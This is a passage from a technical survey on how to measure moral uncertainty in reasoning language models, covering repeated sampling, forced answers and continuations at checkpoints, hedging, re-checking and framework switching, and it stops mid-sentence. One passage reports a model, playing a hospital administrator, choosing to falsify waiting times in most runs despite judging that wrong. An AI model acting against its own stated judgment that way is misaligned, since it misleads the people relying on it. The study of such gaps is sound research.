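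None of these four was a reasoning model, and newer models have superseded them all. The prompt also asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the spread came from sampling the verdict itself, not from different chains of thought. The low temperature also reduced the spread. If a verdict depends on one token, sampling at a temperature of 0.4 raises the odds to the power 1/0.4 = 2.5, which turns a 65/35 split into 82/18. In a reasoning trace, the temperature affects every token, and its effect on the verdict has no simple formula. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did run four reasoning models, but they report how often the verdicts changed between prompt formats (19.4 per cent of the time), which is a different test from repeating one prompt.

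### Repeated runs of reasoning models

*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) ran DeepSeek R1 100 times at temperature 0.7 in each of 144 conditions. The model chose between many people and few, young and old, or people of higher and lower status. It made the same choice in all 100 runs in 60.4 per cent of the conditions. This unanimity rate was 79 per cent for many against few and about 50 per cent for each of the other two comparisons. A hundred unanimous runs put the true probability of that choice above 0.96, so R1 was close to deterministic in these conditions at that temperature. In the remaining 40 per cent of conditions, it gave each answer at least once.

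Himmelreich's results for o3-mini on the footbridge dilemma are much more divided. In 71 of 100 runs with a full description of the case, the model said that one should push the person. When asked whether pushing is morally permissible, it said yes in 53. With 100 runs, sampling error is up to 10 percentage points either way, so the second result is compatible with an even split. On the original short prompt, which named the dilemma without describing it, o3-mini refused 86 times. The spread depends heavily on the prompt, so no single figure can be taken as the model's uncertainty about the footbridge case.

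Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ABHBench*, took their dilemmas from *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game whose protagonists are androids. At each decision point they sampled the model's choice repeatedly, presenting every order of the options equally often. They define certainty for a decision with k options as

certainty = 1 − H / log₂ k

and average it over decisions. It is 1 when the model always makes the same choice and 0 when its choices are evenly spread. The score was 0.636 for o3-mini, 0.787 for o3 and 0.885 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its thinking mode on. Li and colleagues describe o3-mini's decisions in critical scenarios as near random. That is fair for some of them, such as whether an android should push away an aggressive man, which it chose 51.7 per cent of the time. As a description of the average it's too strong, since a model that split 93 to 7 on every two-option decision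 would score about the same. Some of the spread also came from the order of the options. In one scene, o3-mini chose to take a gun 64.4 per cent of the time when that option came first and 39.0 per cent when it came second. The certainty metric pools the two orders, so it counts this order effect as uncertainty.

A program that chose at random scored 0.005 on this metric rather than 0, probably because of small-sample bias. The formula above predicts 0.006 for two options and 118 samples, which is the number of samples Li and colleagues drew per model for a related set of text dilemmas.

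Huang's study tested 23 configurations of ten models at temperature 1, including 2026 models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In one part, the models rated the acceptability of the two courses of action in each of 20 dilemmas, on scales such as 0 to 10. When Huang repeated an identical question, all the repeats gave the same rating in 40 per cent of cases. In the typical configuration, random variation between repeats made up only 9.8 per cent of the variance across logically equivalent forms of the question, and differences between the forms made up the rest. Repeating one wording, however many times, would therefore miss most of the instability. These results are for ratings rather than verdicts, and some ratings did not follow a reasoning trace, because some configurations had reasoning switched off and others let the model skip it. Claude Sonnet 5 on low effort, for example,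 used no reasoning tokens in 99.1 per cent of calls.

Comparing numbers across these studies is not a reliable way to rank models, because the sampling temperatures alone ranged from 0.3 to 1. Researchers often can't use the same temperature for reasoning models. Huang notes that the interfaces to these models reject any temperature other than the default of 1, and Li and colleagues used medium reasoning effort where they couldn't set the temperature.

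### What the spread leaves out and what it adds

A divided model that always reports the likelier option will show no spread at all, however many traces one samples. Huang's data suggest that models differ a great deal in how closely they follow this rule. For each configuration, Huang compared the forced choices with the model's stance θ, which is the difference between its acceptability ratings for the two courses of action and runs from −1 to 1. Leaving aside a term for the effect of question format, the fitted probability of choosing the first course is

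P = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ/s))

where a small s means that the choice snaps from one side to the other as soon as the stance leaves zero. The fitted values of s ranged from 0.03, for Opus 5 at maximum reasoning, to 0.95. With a slight lean of θ = 0.1, the formula gives a 97 per cent chance of choosing the favoured course when s is 0.03 and a 53 per cent chance when it is 0.95. An acceptability rating isn't a credence, and only dilemmas near the tipping point can pin s down. Still, two models can rate a dilemma almost identically and show completely different spreads of verdicts, all at the same temperature.

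Entropy also depends on the options available. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked models which of two patients should get a scarce treatment, such as a kidney, when one patient's drinking or smoking may have contributed to the illness. The models could also choose to decide at random, and this was their default. A model could give that answer in every trace, with an entropy of 0, either because it found the two claims evenly balanced or because it firmly believed that past behaviour shouldn't count. We can't tell which from the verdicts alone, though the models did tend to say that allocating by behaviour would be unfair.

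The spread can also overstate moral uncertainty, because chance differences in early wording can lead traces to different verdicts. Suppose, in the doctor example, that half of the traces open with the harm to the third party and end in "permissible" 95 per cent of the time, while the other half open with the patient's trust and do so 35 per cent of the time. The overall share is 65 per cent and the entropy is 0.93 bits. Once we know the first sentence, the average entropy falls to 0.61 bits, so that sentence accounts for about a third of the spread.

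Whether that third is moral uncertainty depends on what the openings contain. Harm and trust are both relevant to the question, and a model whose verdict depends on which it considers first plausibly hasn't settled how to weigh them, as can happen with people. If the openings differ only in phrasing, such as "Okay, so" and "Let me think", the spread is noise. To check this with an open model, researchers can write different openings, have the model continue from each many times, and compare the shares of verdicts. A large difference between two openings with no moral content would mean that at least part of the measured spread is unrelated to the dilemma.

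## Stopping the reasoning early to read a provisional verdict

Repeated sampling recovers the spread of a model's verdicts, but only at the end of each trace. In a trace that finishes at 0.99, the model may have favoured its final verdict only slightly for most of the reasoning, or it may have favoured a different verdict earlier. To find out, a researcher can measure how strongly the model favours each verdict at a checkpoint part-way through the trace.

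There are two easily confused ways to read a provisional verdict. One is to cut the reasoning off at a checkpoint and make the model answer immediately. The other is to let the model continue reasoning from that checkpoint many times and record the verdict it reaches each time. The two methods can give very different results, even at the same checkpoint of the same trace.

### Answering at once and reasoning on

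To obtain forced answers:

1. Generate one complete trace and choose checkpoints in it, such as the end of every sentence.
2. At each checkpoint, give the model the question and the trace up to that point, then the marker that closes the reasoning and a short answer prompt such as "Verdict:".
3. Read the probabilities of "permissible" and "impermissible" as the next word and rescale them to add up to 1.

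*Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes this procedure for questions with four options. It takes little compute, because each checkpoint needs only one run of the network over existing text. If the answer is longer than one token, the model has to generate a few more tokens.

To obtain the continuation distribution:

1. Generate one complete trace and choose checkpoints, as before.
2. At each checkpoint, give the model the question and the trace up to that point, leave the reasoning open, and let the model write on until it gives a final verdict. Do this N times.
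3. Record the share of the N verdicts that are "permissible".

This is far more expensive. Gonzàlez i Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, work out the cost for a trace of K tokens with a checkpoint every s tokens:

continuations = N × (⌈K/s⌉ + 1)

They sampled 16 continuations at each checkpoint and placed a checkpoint every 16 tokens, so a trace at their limit of 600 tokens takes 624 continuations. Early checkpoints also need longer continuations than late ones, so the number of generated tokens grows with the square of the trace length. Qwen3.5's traces on moral scenarios average 2,639 tokens. At that length, even ten evenly spaced checkpoints with 20 continuations each would take about 264,000 tokens, five times as many as 20 fresh traces.

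A forced answer shows which verdict the model would give if it had to stop now, while the continuation distribution shows where the reasoning is likely to end up from here. Before any reasoning, the continuation distribution is the spread of verdicts over repeated traces, and the forced answer is the model's answer without reasoning. In the doctor example, the figure for "permissible" was 0.65 in the continuation distribution and 0.58 in the forced answer.

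Either procedure requires a model that will accept a partial trace as input, which mostly means an open one.

### Why the continuation entropy has to fall

Write z₁…z_k for the trace up to checkpoint k, and p_k for the probability that the finished trace will end in "permissible":

p_k = P(permissible | x, z₁…z_k)

Between this checkpoint and the next, the model will write some passage w. There are many passages it could write, and p_k is an average over all of them:

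p_k = Σ_w P(w | x, z₁…z_k) × P(permissible | x, z₁…z_k, w)

The last factor is the value that p will have at the next checkpoint if the model writes w. The sum is therefore the expected next value:

p_k = E[p_{k+1} | x, z₁…z_k]

A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value. For example, if a forecaster knew that tomorrow's forecast would be higher on average, today's forecast should already be higher. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) prove in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* that the probability that a model's final answer to a maths problem is correct forms a martingale. The proof doesn't require a correct answer to exist, so it also applies to the probability that the final answer is "permissible". It does require the model and sampling settings to stay the same throughout.

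The fall in entropy follows from the shape of the entropy curve, which bends downwards everywhere. If p moves up in some continuations and down in others, the average of the entropies at the new values is lower than the entropy at the old one:

E[H(p_{k+1}) | x, z₁…z_k] ≤ H(p_k)

The two sides are equal only if the next passage never changes p.

Suppose that a trace in the doctor example has reached a checkpoint where p is 0.65. With probability 0.6 the next passage dwells on the harm to the third party, and p rises to 0.90. With probability 0.4 it dwells on the patient's trust, and p falls to 0.275. The average hasn't moved:

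0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.275 = 0.65

Writing one passage reduced the entropy from 0.93 bits to either 0.47 or 0.85. The mean of those two values, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.62 bits, so the model lost a third of its uncertainty on average.

Entropy can't rise on average over everything the model might have written, but it can still rise along a particular trace. If a later passage took p from 0.90 back to 0.60, for example, the entropy would rise from 0.47 to 0.97 bits.

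The continuation entropy starts at the total entropy of the verdict and falls, on average, to the within-trace uncertainty. The difference is the between-trace uncertainty, which is 0.86 bits in the doctor example.

Falling entropy alone is not evidence of moral insight. A model could settle an evenly balanced dilemma by writing out an imaginary coin toss and following the result. Its continuation entropy would drop from 1 bit to 0 at the word "heads", without any moral thinking. The same drop would occur if the model found a decisive consideration. Distinguishing the two cases requires reading the text at the point where p changes, then testing whether that content caused the change.

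### Why forced answers can drift

Forced answers need not obey this rule. Let f_k be the probability of "permissible" when the model must answer at checkpoint k. The derivation above worked because p_k and p_{k+1} are forecasts of the same event, the verdict at the end of the trace. But f_k and f_{k+1} are probabilities of answers to two different prompts, each with a closing marker that the model didn't choose to write there, so the average of the later probabilities need not match the earlier one.

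The clearest case is arithmetic, where a model guesses if forced to answer before doing a long multiplication but is usually right if forced to answer afterward. This improvement is predictable, so the forced answers do not follow a martingale.

The size of the predictable part is easy to write down. At the end of the trace, the forced answer should agree with the final verdict, so the expected final value of f, seen from checkpoint k, is p_k. It follows that

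p_k − f_k = E[f_end − f_k | x, z₁…z_k]

The gap between the two readings is the expected remaining change in the forced answer. If the figures for the doctor example were exact, the gap would start at 0.65 − 0.58 = 0.07, so the model's reasoning would on average move it slightly towards "permissible".

The entropy of forced answers can also rise on average. A model might give "permissible" a probability of 0.95 when asked at once, but about 0.6 whenever it has first listed the considerations on each side. Its forced-answer entropy would then rise from 0.29 bits to 0.97. A change in forced-answer entropy can therefore provide information about the effect of reasoning that a fall in continuation entropy can't, although it is harder to interpret because models copy conclusions they have already stated.

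Zhou and colleagues measured the gap on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. They sampled four continuations from each of 379 checkpoints where a small model distilled from DeepSeek R1 gave a correct forced answer. Of these continuations, 96.4 per cent ended with the correct answer. All four were correct at 348 of the checkpoints, so the two readings mostly agreed.

After the reasoning trace was altered, forced answers often differed from those the model reached when it kept reasoning. At 90 of these checkpoints, Zhou and colleagues inserted a passage that claimed there had been an error and gave a wrong answer. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model was correct only 32.2 per cent of the time and repeated the planted answer 64.4 per cent of the time. When allowed to keep reasoning, it was correct 93.6 per cent of the time, compared with 94.4 per cent without the planted passage.

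A forced answer seems to depend heavily on the last conclusion stated in the text, even one the model is about to reject. This looks like the implicit answer conditioning that Welch and colleagues described. In mathematics, the model can recover from a planted conclusion by redoing the calculation. It is unclear whether it would recover as well from a planted moral conclusion, because there is no calculation to redo.

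The two readings also identify different parts of a trace as important. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied both to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model's traces on ten hard maths problems, using one correct and one incorrect trace per problem. At each sentence they drew 100 forced answers and, separately, 100 continuations, and measured how far the sentence shifted each distribution. Calculation sentences shifted the forced answers most, while sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about earlier steps had the larger effect on the continuations.

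Bogdan and colleagues explain the difference by noting that the model may be bound to write a certain sentence eventually. The forced answer changes only when that sentence appears, whereas the continuations reflect it from the start. Moral traces could behave the same way. If a model always weighs the harm to third parties at some point, the forced answer will change sharply at that passage and the continuation distribution will hardly move.

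### How often the provisional answer changes

The largest set of forced-answer results comes from Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*. They made several Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B give an answer after every sentence of reasoning on four tasks: four-option multiple-choice questions, maths problems with a numeric answer, writing a search query, and choosing a software tool for a user's request.

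Their main result is that Qwen3-4B's provisional answer changed on only 32 per cent of questions, and that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The table shows how much this varies by task, with raw results and results after smoothing, which ignores a new answer until it has lasted for several sentences.

| Task (Qwen3-4B) | Answer never changed, raw / smoothed | Changes per question, raw / smoothed | Tokens after the last change, raw / smoothed |
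|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% / 67.0% | 3.59 / 0.61 | 555 / 867 |
| Numeric maths | 19.4% / 23.5% | 7.15 / 1.64 | 847 / 1,193 |
| Search query | 53.5% / 63.0% | 0.85 / 0.41 | 148 / 107 |
| Tool choice | 97.7% / 98.8% | 0.21 / 0.02 | 647 / 856 |

The model changed its answer on about four in five maths questions. The overall share is low in large part because it hardly ever changed its answer on tool choice. Smoothing also affects the overall figures. The smoothed results come close to the headline figures if the share of changes is weighted by the number of questions in each task and the token count is a plain average across tasks. Averaged in the same two ways, the raw results give 37 per cent and about 550 tokens.

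The models also settle on answers later than "decide early" suggests. When a multiple-choice answer changed, the last raw change came about 64 per cent of the way through the reasoning. Removing all the reasoning lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 14.6 percentage points on multiple choice and about 60 on maths. On three harder sets of exam and competition questions, the raw answer changed on 61 to 73 per cent of questions, 11 to 14 times on average.

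On multiple-choice questions, Datta and colleagues recorded the option with the highest probability at each step. This measure misses large changes in confidence that leave the top option the same. If an option's probability climbs from 0.55 to 0.99 during the reasoning, the answer counts as never having changed. The measure also exaggerates small changes near a tie, which we should expect on a contested dilemma. If the probability of one of two options moves back and forth between 0.49 and 0.51, the answer counts as changing repeatedly.

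In their continuation study, Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues tested sixteen open models on school arithmetic, competition algebra and science questions. Only one model, a distilled version of DeepSeek R1, was trained for long reasoning, and a 600-token limit kept every trace short. They counted how often the leading answer changed from one checkpoint to the next and recorded the point of commitment, the earliest point after which a single answer keeps at least 80 per cent of the continuations until the end.

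The point of commitment came very early in some traces and very late in others, with a standard deviation of 0.40 on a scale from 0 (the start of the trace) to 1 (the end). Nearly two-thirds of the variance was among traces from the same model on the same task. The researchers attribute this share to differences between individual traces, but they drew only one trace per question, so it must also include differences between questions.

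Instruction tuning, which trains a raw model to follow requests, made models commit to an answer earlier and change their leading answer less often. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 delayed commitment. These comparisons suggest that the timing of commitment depends on training and settings as well as on the question.

With only 16 continuations per checkpoint, counting how often the leading verdict changes can mislead, because sampling noise alone can produce repeated reversals. If the true split on a dilemma stays at 60 to 40, the less favoured verdict will still lead at about 14 per cent of checkpoints, and the two will tie at about another 14 per cent.

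Entropy doesn't show which answer is more probable, and because this is a mathematical property, it should hold for moral questions too. A model that gives "permissible" a probability of 0.9 has the same entropy as one that gives it 0.1, so a trace could switch from one verdict to the other with only a brief rise in entropy. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues also found traces with nearly matching entropy curves that favoured different answers along the way. A study of moral traces should therefore report the probability of a named verdict alongside the entropy.

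Neither study used moral tasks. The closest moral evidence comes from *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), which tested whether models act on their own moral judgment. In one of its 248 scenarios, a hospital administrator can falsify waiting times to win a bonus that protects jobs, including her own. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct judged, after some reasoning, that she should report the true waiting times. When asked to play the administrator and reply with a single letter, it chose to falsify them in 20 of 32 runs.

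When OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reasoned about what was at stake before acting, they chose the violation less often than after a non-moral task of the same length. For OLMo-3, most of that reasoning hit a 512-token limit, and a forced "Answer:" then elicited the choice. This shows that unfinished moral reasoning can shift a choice. But because the choice was measured at only one checkpoint, the result can't show when the shift happened or what the model would have chosen if it had kept reasoning.

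### Half an argument is a strange thing to answer from

Reasoning models learn to answer after they finish reasoning. A trace that stops mid-argument and jumps to a verdict is unlike most of their training data, so the forced answer may partly reflect how a model handles unusual input.

Moral reasoning makes this worse, because a balanced trace often presents one side in full before the other. The figures below, also invented, show how one trace on the doctor's question might develop.

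| Checkpoint | Forced answer: probability of "permissible" | Continuations ending in "permissible" | Entropy of the continuations (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reasoning | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| After the patient's claim to secrecy | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| After the harm to the third party | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| After weighing the two | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| End of the trace | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

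When forced to answer after the passage on secrecy, the model answers "impermissible". But it was always likely to discuss the harm next, and the verdicts it reaches when allowed to continue barely change. The forced answer reflects only the half of the case covered so far, so it doesn't show that the model first thought the disclosure wrong and later changed its mind.

The wording of the answer prompt is another difficulty. Bogdan and colleagues used a sentence beginning with "Therefore", which presents the answer as following from whatever came last. Datta and colleagues started a line of code for the model to complete. Zhou and colleagues tested their own prompt on truncated traces where the model also gave an answer unaided. The two answers were either both right or both wrong in 85.7 per cent of cases. That is reassuring for an average over many maths problems, but a mismatch in one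 case out of seven would matter a lot on a close dilemma.

Reblitz-Richardson reports a moral example of the same problem. Chat models normally take input in a layout with markers around each message. When the study measured OLMo-3 and a related model without that layout, in scenarios with no pressure to misbehave, the difference between their moral judgments and their choices changed sign. It did not change sign in a Llama model. Researchers who force moral verdicts should try several answer prompts and both orders of the options, and report how much the results differ.

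Continuations avoid the closing marker and the early answer prompt, so the model is doing what it normally does. But they still depend on everything already in the trace. Feng and colleagues found that deleting abandoned attempts from maths traces raised accuracy, which suggests that arguments a model has given up continue to influence it.

### What to report when every checkpoint gives a different number

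The continuation entropies in the last table run from 0.97 bits down to 0.08. Each correctly describes the model at one point in the same trace, and no principle singles out one of them as the model's uncertainty about the dilemma. Researchers who are free to pick the checkpoint can therefore largely choose their result.

Stopping every trace halfway might interrupt one model before it has properly started its analysis and another after it has reached its verdict, because models spend their tokens differently. Many begin by retelling the story. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva looked for early commitment in moral traces, they excluded that summary and checked whether a verdict emerged in the first third of the analysis that followed.

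The value before any reasoning is the least arbitrary single number, if it is estimated from sampled continuations. It doesn't depend on any particular trace, and it describes the range of verdicts users would receive. It also needs no checkpoints, since it is the same measurement as repeated sampling. Forcing an answer before any reasoning takes even less compute, but it leaves out whatever the reasoning contributes.

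Reporting the whole curve gives the most information. The average drop in continuation entropy across a passage is the number of bits of information the passage gives about the verdict, so a researcher can see whether the verdict depends on a moral consideration or on incidental wording. A single trace isn't enough to show this, because its curve could easily have moved in the opposite direction.

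Averages over unfinished traces can mislead because traces drop out as they finish. Zhou and colleagues found that the accuracy of forced answers among unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, even though accuracy rose by 8.5 points in the traces still running at the end. The average fell because the traces that finished early were mostly correct and no longer counted. On moral questions, easy cases might also finish first, so average uncertainty could seem to grow with longer reasoning even if it shrank in every trace. Following a fixed group of traces avoids this.

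Some methods compress the curve into one score. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, force an answer after each reasoning step with the prompt "Final Answer:" and take a weighted average of the probability of the answer that the model eventually gave:

score = Σᵢ wᵢqᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, with wᵢ = e^(βi/T)

Here qᵢ is that probability at step i, T is the number of steps, and a positive β gives more weight to later steps. They tested the score on multiple-choice questions with two ordinary chat models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and don't report results for moral questions separately. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, a large set of academic questions, a correct answer had a higher score than an incorrect one 75.9 per cent of the time. A score based on the probabilities of all the tokens in the output reached 53.3 per cent, where chance is 50. Weighting all steps equally gave 75.2 per cent, so nearly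 all of the gain came from looking at intermediate steps.

Equal weights would be better for measuring moral uncertainty. Yu and colleagues found that their results levelled off at a β between about 5 and 10. With ten steps and a β of 5, the last step alone carries 40 per cent of the weight, when the probability has usually saturated. A trace that stayed at 0.55 for nine steps and jumped to 0.99 at the tenth would score 0.72 with those weights and 0.59 with equal ones. Neither score can show whether another trace would have favoured the opposite verdict.

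The point of last change is the easiest measure to explain but the least useful. It depends on how closely the checkpoints are spaced, how long a new answer must last before it counts, and which procedure is used. In the invented trace, the forced answer changes sides twice, while the continuations never do. Its main weakness is that it measures when the answer last changed, not how uncertain the model is. A model that stays at 0.55 throughout has no last change, and neither does one that stays at 0.99.

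## Signs of doubt in the reasoning text and stated confidence

Repeated traces and checkpoints take many runs of the model. The text of a single trace requires no extra runs, and it often looks full of doubt. In the doctor example, a trace might contain "perhaps the patient's trust matters more" or "wait, would a warning be enough?" and still end with a probability of 0.99 on "permissible". If passages like these are more common on contested dilemmas, a single trace contains information that is missing from its final-answer probability.

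### Hedging words

The simplest signal is a count of hedges. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva listed uncertain words such as "seems", "perhaps" and "possibly" and confident ones such as "clearly" and "obviously", then computed

net stance = 100 × (confident words − uncertain words) / total words

They applied this score to the explanations that GPT-4.1 and three other non-reasoning models gave after their verdicts on Reddit conflicts, not to reasoning traces. Of all the edits to the stories, retelling them in the third person increased the confidence of the explanations most and flipped the most verdicts (27.3 per cent). The wording therefore became more confident where the verdicts were least stable. But the score shifted by only 0.082, which amounts to one more confident word, or one fewer hedge, in about 1,200 words.

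Matching text against a list of hedging words doesn't show what the doubt is about. "Perhaps a warning would prevent the harm" expresses doubt about a fact, while "perhaps trust outweighs the harm" expresses moral doubt. "It seems fair to say" may express no doubt.

There is some evidence that hedges in a trace affect the confidence a model later reports. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, had R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, answer trivia questions and choose one of ten confidence bands. They then had GPT-4.1 remove or rephrase hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" in the traces, and asked the model for its answer and confidence again. Accuracy hardly changed, but the expected calibration error rose from 0.042 to 0.109. To compute this error, one sorts the n answers into M groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between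 confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in group m. Without the hedges, the model became overconfident and gave almost every answer either 95 or 65 per cent. But it got better at ranking. The chance that a correct answer received higher confidence than an incorrect one rose from 0.782 to 0.837. The hedges had kept the general level of confidence down without helping to separate right answers from wrong ones.

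Signs of doubt in the reasoning text don't always lower the stated confidence. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that models often write that it is difficult to decide between two options and then give a wrong answer with high confidence. In its experiments on question-answering tasks, particular phrases in the reasoning also tended to push the final confidence too high. A model may therefore call a moral question hard in its reasoning and still give a confident verdict, so a count of hedges alone is weak evidence of how close the verdict was.

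### Re-checking a verdict

Re-checking a conclusion seems to be better evidence of doubt than an isolated "perhaps". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva looked for three kinds of re-checking in reasoning traces: comparing the conclusion with the stated facts, reconsidering an initial leaning, and trying another interpretation of the situation. Two people labelled 100 traces and agreed 94.9 per cent of the time on whether re-checking was present. A language model labelled the full set, and its labels matched the human ones 87 per cent of the time.

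The full set contained 9,831 traces from Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, each judging 1,200 mostly edited Reddit posts under three prompt formats. Re-checking appeared in 45.8 per cent of the traces. It would probably be rarer on ordinary posts, because the researchers balanced the sample across four kinds of verdict, whereas more than half of the verdicts in their whole collection put the other party at fault, which is the most stable verdict.

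Verdicts agreed across the three formats 37.9 per cent of the time when re-checking appeared under all of them, compared with 76.2 per cent when it never appeared. The models also agreed with each other less often on posts with a lot of re-checking (24.6 per cent) than on posts with little (81.7 per cent).

The natural explanation is that hard posts both prompt re-checking and produce unstable verdicts. The gap in agreement between models supports this, since models from different companies are unlikely to disagree on the same posts by accident. When one model re-checked a post, the others reportedly did so 85.2 per cent of the time, but this may be weak support. If a model counts as re-checking a post when it does so under any of the three formats, a rate of 45.8 per cent per trace would give about 84 per cent by chance alone.

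Alternatively, re-checking may itself make verdicts unstable, because each reconsideration gives the model another chance to change sides. To separate the two explanations, one could test whether the posts that prompt re-checking in reasoning models also produce more flips in models that write no trace. Either way, the correlations are modest, at −0.27 for agreement across formats and −0.41 for agreement between models, so re-checking accounts for 7 and 17 per cent of the variation, respectively.

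QwQ-32B re-checked in 63 per cent of its traces, a high rate, but it was the least stable of the four reasoning models in the study. It changed its verdict 22.9 per cent of the time, compared with 17.2 to 18.7 per cent for the others, and 26.9 per cent of the time after trivial edits to the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe traces that cycle through alternatives with "but wait" and never settle on a consistent conclusion. These results suggest that frequent re-checking does not resolve hard cases.

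These results are consistent with each other if re-checking depends on both the dilemma and the model's habits. A re-check from a model that seldom re-checks would then be more informative than one from QwQ-32B. Researchers should compare the re-checking in each trace with that model's usual rate, not rank models by how often they re-check. But the evidence about habits is limited, because only three of the models had traces to analyse.

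Many re-checks do not produce a different answer. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, counted answer proposals, which are sentences where a model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop. Their questions covered mathematics, science and general knowledge, but not morality. The average trace contained about eight proposals, yet about 87 per cent of traces contained only one distinct answer.

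| Model | Traces with one distinct answer | Proposals in those traces | Proposals in traces with two answers | Proposals in traces with three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 84.4% | 8.6 | 16.8 | 26.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 89.3% | 6.0 | 11.3 | 23.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 87.6% | 4.7 | 11.2 | 16.7 |

The average of eight includes traces in which the model changed its answer. Traces in which it kept one answer still averaged between 4.7 and 8.6 proposals, which is a lot of confirmation. Qwen3-4B's forced answers on maths changed far more often, but those include early guesses, whereas Cheng and colleagues counted only answers the model reached without being cut off.

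The number of repeated proposals carries some information about real changes of mind, since traces with three or more answers had at least three times as many proposals as traces with one. Cheng and colleagues also asked the models for a confidence rating after each proposal and found a direction in their internal activations that separated high ratings from low ones. Pushing the activations towards high confidence part-way through a trace removed about four later proposals on average, and pushing them towards low confidence added nearly five. Something related to confidence therefore influences whether these models go on checking.

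A model can re-check its answer because its confidence is low, even when it isn't considering another answer. For a moral trace, it would be useful to record each proposed verdict as well as the number of proposals. A trace that reaches "permissible" six times differs from one that alternates between "permissible" and "impermissible", reaching each three times, but counting "but wait" would not distinguish them.

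### Switching between ethical frameworks

In a moral trace, unlike a maths trace, a model can switch from one kind of argument to another. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) gives the example of a model deciding whether a doctor should break confidentiality. The model might start from a duty, turn to the doctor's character and finish by weighing harms and benefits.

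They had GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B answer 1,200 questions from three moral benchmarks in four steps: identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate from multiple perspectives, and reach a judgment. Another model then divided 100 points at each step among five ethical frameworks: Kantian duty, utilitarianism, virtue ethics and two theories that ground morality in agreement. The framework with the most points is the dominant one, written fₜ for step t, and the drift rate is the share of the three transitions at which it changes:

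drift rate = (number of steps t from 1 to 3 with fₜ ≠ fₜ₊₁) / 3

The average drift rate was between 0.554 and 0.577, depending on the model. Only 16.4 to 17.8 per cent of answers kept the same dominant framework throughout.

These numbers may overstate how much the reasoning changed direction. The prompt imposed the four steps, so the answers aren't ordinary reasoning traces. All three models moved towards utilitarianism at the third step, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that asking for multiple perspectives may lead models to compare costs and benefits. The dominant framework typically had only about 35 of the 100 points, so a slight change of emphasis could count as a switch.

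It is also unclear whether the switches were justified. An automated score for this, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.191 for Llama. But the 17.7 per cent of answers without any switch automatically scored 1, so the answers that did switch must have averaged less than 0.02. Human annotators judged the switches they saw to be logically justified 94.4 per cent of the time. The automated score may have required a more explicit justification than the annotators did, but with a gap this large we can't use it to tell whether switching is a sign of confusion.

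Switching frameworks may even be a reason for more confidence. In the confidentiality example, duty, character and consequences all end up supporting disclosure, and a verdict that several theories support depends less on which theory is true. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, accuracy was 60.8 per cent when the models followed the four steps and could use any framework, but 53.4 per cent when they had to stick to one. However, persuasive attacks were 1.29 times as likely to succeed on answers with unstable frameworks, so switching may be linked to fragile verdicts.

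The drift rate doesn't measure whether the frameworks disagree, which is the aspect of switching that matters most for moral uncertainty. A better measure would record the verdict each framework supports in the trace. If the duty to keep secrets supports "impermissible" and the consequences support "permissible", the trace contains a moral conflict, however often it switches between them.

### Trace length and human hesitation

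The number of tokens in a trace is the easiest signal to collect, and its human counterpart is the time a person takes to decide. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, compared the two on content moderation. He showed pairs of invented social media posts to 1,854 people and asked which post in each pair was more likely to violate a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, judged the same pairs.

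Davidson controlled the difficulty by varying the offensive language in each pair of posts. If one post contains a racist slur and the other only a mild insult, the choice is quick. If both contain the same slur, the decision has to depend on other things, such as the topic or the replies. People took about 31 per cent longer on pairs with the same slur, and the models wrote traces 51 to 306 per cent longer. Because Davidson set the difficulty in advance, this is better evidence than a correlation between how long people take and how long the traces are.

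The results for individual decisions were much weaker. Trace length and human response time had a correlation of 0.15 to 0.19, so one explained at most 4 per cent of the variation in the other. The correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when both were averaged for each of the 28 combinations of offensive language. Averaging reduces the noise from distracted participants and individual traces. Average trace length can therefore identify types of case that people find difficult, but the length of one trace is weak evidence of how difficult people find a particular decision.

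A task can also be difficult without leaving the model uncertain. Two posts with the same slur take longer to compare because there is more to read and weigh, but the model may still reach the same verdict every time. The model also had to apply a given policy, which leaves less room for moral disagreement than the doctor's question. A study of contested dilemmas would need to compare trace length with the spread of verdicts within one model, because average trace lengths on moral scenarios differ between models by a factor of about 80.

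### Entropy at every token

With an open model, one can measure uncertainty at each token instead of looking for it in the words. At position t, the entropy of the next token is

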